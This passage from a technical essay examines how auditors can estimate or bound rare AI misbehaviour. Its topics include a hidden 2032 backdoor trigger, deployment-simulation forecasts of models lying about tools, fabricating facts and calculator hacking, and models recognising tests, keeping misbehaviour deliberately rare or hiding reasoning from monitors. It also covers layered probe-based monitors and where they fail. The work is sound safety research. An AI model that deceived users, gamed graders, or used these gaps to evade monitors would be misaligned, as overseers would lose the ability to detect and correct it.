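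Weak and strong firings may also have different causes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the number of texts about those landmarks doesn't determine how many are about the bridge. The same could be true of a deception feature that fires weakly on crime fiction and strongly when the model lies to a user.

This problem could be worst for the most useful features. When the sum w · x + b is below zero, it may mostly reflect unrelated activity that happens to point slightly in the feature's direction. A good feature fires because its concept is present, not because enough of this noise has added up. Its firings would then form a separate group that can't be predicted from the trend in the noise. This is the situation that produces Schwarzer and Niekum's occupancy term.

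Even an accurate forecast would give only a firing rate, not precision or sensitivity. Precision might follow its own trend, since labels tend to fit strong firings better than weak ones. But that pattern comes from firings people have read, so an auditor would be guessing whether it holds for stronger ones that nobody has seen.

### A hidden trigger

Hilton describes a model that checks, with every input, whether it is 2032 yet. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, but does something completely different once it is 2032.

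A model that lacks the trigger but is otherwise identical to this one would give every reply the same probability on any input that doesn't set off the trigger. The two models would therefore have the same elicitation probabilities, and so the same ten highest scores, fitted line and forecast. That forecast can be right for at most one of them, and no amount of further data of the same kind can show which.

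Suppose the trigger appears in one query in 10 million. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. A service that handles 100 million queries a day would receive it about ten times a day.

Blending doesn't solve this. On a prompt without the trigger, Logit Path Extrapolation estimates how often the original model would comply for ordinary reasons, and that estimate may be correct for that prompt. Activation strength doesn't help with an exact password either, since a near miss may produce no more activity than any other text. The SAE might also lack a feature for the trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that if inputs that lead to catastrophe are rare, an SAE's training data is unlikely to contain them, so the SAE may not learn the features that matter for them.

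Researchers at the centre hope to find triggers by studying the model's structure instead of extending a trend. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves badly only when three neurons all fire, each checking a different detail of a document, such as the president's name. A researcher who could see this structure might estimate the chance of all three firing together without finding a document that fools the model. If a behaviour needed 20 independent features, each active on 1 percent of inputs, its probability would be (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Such an estimate requires knowing which features matter and how they depend on each other.

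Some triggers may still produce a trend that can be extrapolated. The Alignment Research Center argues that a model which only pretends to be safe during testing will probably mistake a test for the real situation occasionally, however good it is at recognising tests. If more convincing tests produce more of these mistakes, the probability of eliciting the behaviour might rise gradually as tests get closer to the dangerous cases. This would help forecast triggers that depend on the model's judgement, such as whether a document really dates from 2032. An exact password would produce no such gradual rise, so a forecast that looks reliable in testing still has to be checked against real traffic.

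## Observation of deployed models: what traffic data can rule out

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method for forecasting misbehavior in OpenAI's models, called deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between ChatGPT users and an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared this forecast with how often the newer model misbehaved in real traffic. The study used a language model as judge and no SAE features, so it gives an idea of how much a large sample of conversations can establish without such features.

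### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Have a judge (GPT-5 Thinking, with a separate prompt for each category) count the known kinds. The share of replies in each category is the forecast.
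5. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them are with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four. The judge checked the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, just before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

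### How close the forecasts came

Results were mixed for the categories closest to deception. All rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
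| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low.

Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

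A more useful test of the simulation is whether it predicted changes between models. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In the categories both methods cover, 13 rates changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54 percent).

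The two methods disagreed on only five of the 13, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those five concern extremist content, for which Challenging Prompts had produced no failures with any model, so it predicted no change. The comparison is fairly clear evidence that a test can't reveal a trend if it always returns zero, but weaker evidence that the simulation is generally better at predicting direction.

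The registered tests, which scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, are less favourable. The simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same (p = 0.66), although it scored better in 11 of 20 categories. It did beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts. Its lead was clear in the forecasts registered on 20 April (p = 0.006), but it narrowed after Williams and colleagues corrected an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates (p = 0.047). They say that the final result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

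The simulation beat the unchanged-rates assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. These categories matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be. Picking them afterwards because they changed also biases the comparison against the assumption of no change.

### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

Chance doesn't explain why the forecast was so low. The sample contains about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If the forecast used all of them, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, while the observed rate would have produced about 70. A 95 percent interval based on three cases runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the observed rate was eight times the upper end.

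To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and without the errors it introduced, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the production system, and they have since fixed it.

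Tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on files and websites that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, another language model imitated the tools, and a judge tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The basic version fooled the judge 11.6 percent of the time. A version with access to the original session, the code and records of past tool calls fooled it 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge were guessing.

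OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. An auditor who sees no deception in a simulation should therefore not apply the rule of three as if the simulated replies were real traffic, because its bound covers only sampling error.

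### The registered detection threshold

Williams and colleagues also registered a claim about misbehaviour that wasn't on their list. It said that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. The exact threshold is 0.00286 percent, or about 1 reply in 35,000. It is the smallest rate for which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) ≤ 0.05 / 10

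with N at about 700,000. The 0.05 is the total chance of error they allowed, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. They divided it by ten so that the claim would hold even if there were ten new kinds of misbehaviour at once. A behaviour exactly at the threshold would occur 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

Each requirement raises the threshold:

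| Occurrences needed in the sample | Kinds of misbehaviour allowed for | Threshold per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 (the registered claim) | 2.9 |

The first row uses the rule of three. The registered threshold is nearly seven times higher, mostly because it sensibly allows for the possibility that an audit may need more than one example to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour.

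After the release, the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the team had predicted. But this doesn't rule out behaviour that an auditor would care about. In the running example, reviewers confirmed 150 deceptive conversations in 10 million, or 1.5 per 100,000, which is about half the threshold. A new kind of deception that common would have only about a 60 percent chance of occurring ten or more times in 700,000 conversations.

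### What the audit might not notice

The calculation covers only whether the sample contains enough examples of a behaviour. The audit must also detect them, and the registered claim assumes that it always detects a behaviour that has occurred at least ten times.

Suppose instead that the audit detects each occurrence with a fixed probability and must detect ten. If that probability is one half, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000, and if it is one tenth, the threshold rises to 29. If the audit can't detect a behaviour at all, a sample of any size provides no bound on its rate.

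The evidence that the audit works is one case. When the researchers ran it on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which was new with that model. One success in one attempt gives a lower bound of 5 percent on the audit's success rate. The case was also easy, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The researchers call this evidence limited. They could get more by inserting invented kinds of misbehaviour into the sample and checking how many the audit finds. If it found all of 59 varied kinds, the lower bound would rise to 95 percent for similar kinds.

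Accurate forecasts don't show that the judge is accurate either, since the same judge produced both the forecast and the observed rate. If it missed 90 percent of lies in both the simulation and real traffic, the two rates would still agree. False positives could also inflate both rates. The observed rate of unsafe self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would account for more than a quarter of it.

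To detect deception, the judge relies heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For example, the category for fabricated facts covers information the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If models stop writing such indications, the measured rate will fall even if they fabricate just as often.

This may already be starting to happen. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Features and probes could help because they read activations rather than text, but an auditor would have to know how sensitive they are to behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't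 reveal.

### Failures rarer than the sample

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37 percent chance of containing no cases. Measuring the rate with a relative error of 10 percent would take about 20 million replies.

Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10 percent. Lowering their registered threshold to that rate would take around 200 million conversations.

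They propose stratified sampling, which draws more of the sample from conversations likely to produce misalignment and then corrects for the bias. An auditor could use a feature or probe to pick those conversations, but as in the auditor's log, this helps only with failures that the feature or probe detects. The researchers add that even a corrected sample would not be enough if a new model can do things that old conversations don't bring out.

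A model might also keep its misbehaviour rare on purpose. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Mythos Preview could evade safeguards included one on intentionally taking actions very rarely. A model that did this well could keep its misbehaviour below the lowest rate a traffic sample can detect.

### Features in system cards

Developers already use internal signals to investigate rare incidents. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic flagged training transcripts with unusually strong feature activations. In one, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired on words such as "dishonest". Other flagged transcripts contained episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security.

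This kind of search is good for finding examples but poor for counting them. Anthropic set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so in a million ordinary transcripts each feature would flag about 10,000. If ten of the million contained the behaviour and the feature flagged all ten, only one flagged transcript in a thousand would contain it. Reading all 10,000 would take about 330 hours at two minutes each. Ten independent features would together flag about 96,000 transcripts.

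Some later figures describe far more common internal states. According to a summary by the technology company Digital Applied (2026) of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, interpretability tools detected hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 percent of training episodes, with 6 percent actively exploitative. The model almost never put this awareness into words. The episodes came from coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

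Anthropic has also scored the transcripts of its automated behavioural tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect a state, such as awareness of being tested, to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

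The judge's mistakes matter much less for a state this common than for rare events. A false-positive rate of 1 percent would change the 43 percent figure by less than a point. cheema instead criticises the system card for including little or nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 are more relevant to the problem of rare features. Anthropic found some unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (replies or other model outputs). It found no overtly malicious actions, long-horizon strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

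To turn "none found" into an upper bound, an auditor would need to know how many completions the monitoring covered and how sensitive it was to each behaviour. With a million completions and a sensitivity of 50 percent, the bound would be 6 in a million. With a sensitivity of 1 percent, it would be 300 in a million, so undetected deception could be more common than the incidents the monitor found.

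### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conventional test transcripts are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of transcripts from six conventional test sets. Many of the misclassified real conversations came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

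They also searched the written reasoning for metagaming, their term for a model reasoning about how it is being overseen. It appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of simulated ones, compared with 62 percent in tests for scheming and 76 percent in tests for gaming the grader.

Staged lies are still necessary because they provide known cases, which traffic doesn't. But if a feature fires on those lies partly because the model recognises a test, it may be less sensitive to real deception. An auditor can check for this by using honest replies in the same test as a matched control and seeing whether the feature fires on them too.

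### Monitors built on internal signals

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on interpretability research. Lindsey explains that fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better, and tools that do this are becoming the basis for the monitors. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the evidence that features can miss many cases.

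Explaining a known incident takes much less data. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. They already have the transcript, so they don't need to estimate how often such incidents happen. They still need to check that the feature's label is right in that setting, which they can do with a few dozen similar transcripts or by changing the feature and rerunning the model.

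OpenAI uses internal signals to decide which conversations get a closer look. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its internal traffic in layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a language model that reviews the traffic, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. According to *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a LessWrong post, the probes inspect every token the model generates.

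In such a system, later layers can't recover what the first one misses. If three layers each catch 90 percent of the real cases that reach them, the system catches 73 percent. Checking every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. In a log of 10 million conversations with 2,000 tokens each, a rate of one false alarm per million tokens would produce about 20,000 false alarms, so the later layers have to be good at rejecting them.

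OpenAI evaluates its system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. Recorded incidents are valuable because they are real, but they include only cases that someone has already detected. This creates a risk of verification bias unless the audits also sample conversations that no probe flagged.

*ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* describes deployed systems with a narrower purpose, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that also begin with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Both look for misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so their results can't be applied to deception by the model. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

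### Which conversations the evidence covers

A bound estimated from traffic applies only to the kinds of traffic sampled. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business accounts and from companies that build on the model through its API. A failure that appears only when a company's software agent handles invoices could be common in that setting and still be absent from all 700,000 conversations in the sample.

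Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a related distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. It argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in Anthropic's models. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and its listed limitations include forms that are harder to find than expected. Ordinary traffic is much better evidence against misalignment that appears everywhere than against misalignment that appears only in unusual settings.

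Rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models. They say that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. They had sampled from long periods and now think that using only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts. An auditor who does this gets conversations closer to current use, but also a smaller sample and so a higher bound.

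Outside auditors usually can't see this traffic. To test how well they could forecast without it, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations mostly from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 percent of the time. For the misalignment categories, the average error was 2.5-fold when the judge could read the model's private reasoning and 3.1-fold when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

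These estimates are useful for common misbehaviour. But even if an outsider with a perfect judge found no deception in 100,000 replies, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 for conversations like those in WildChat, which is twice the rate of confirmed deception in the auditor's log. Lowering that bound would take more public conversations, or access to the developer's traffic and the model's activations.
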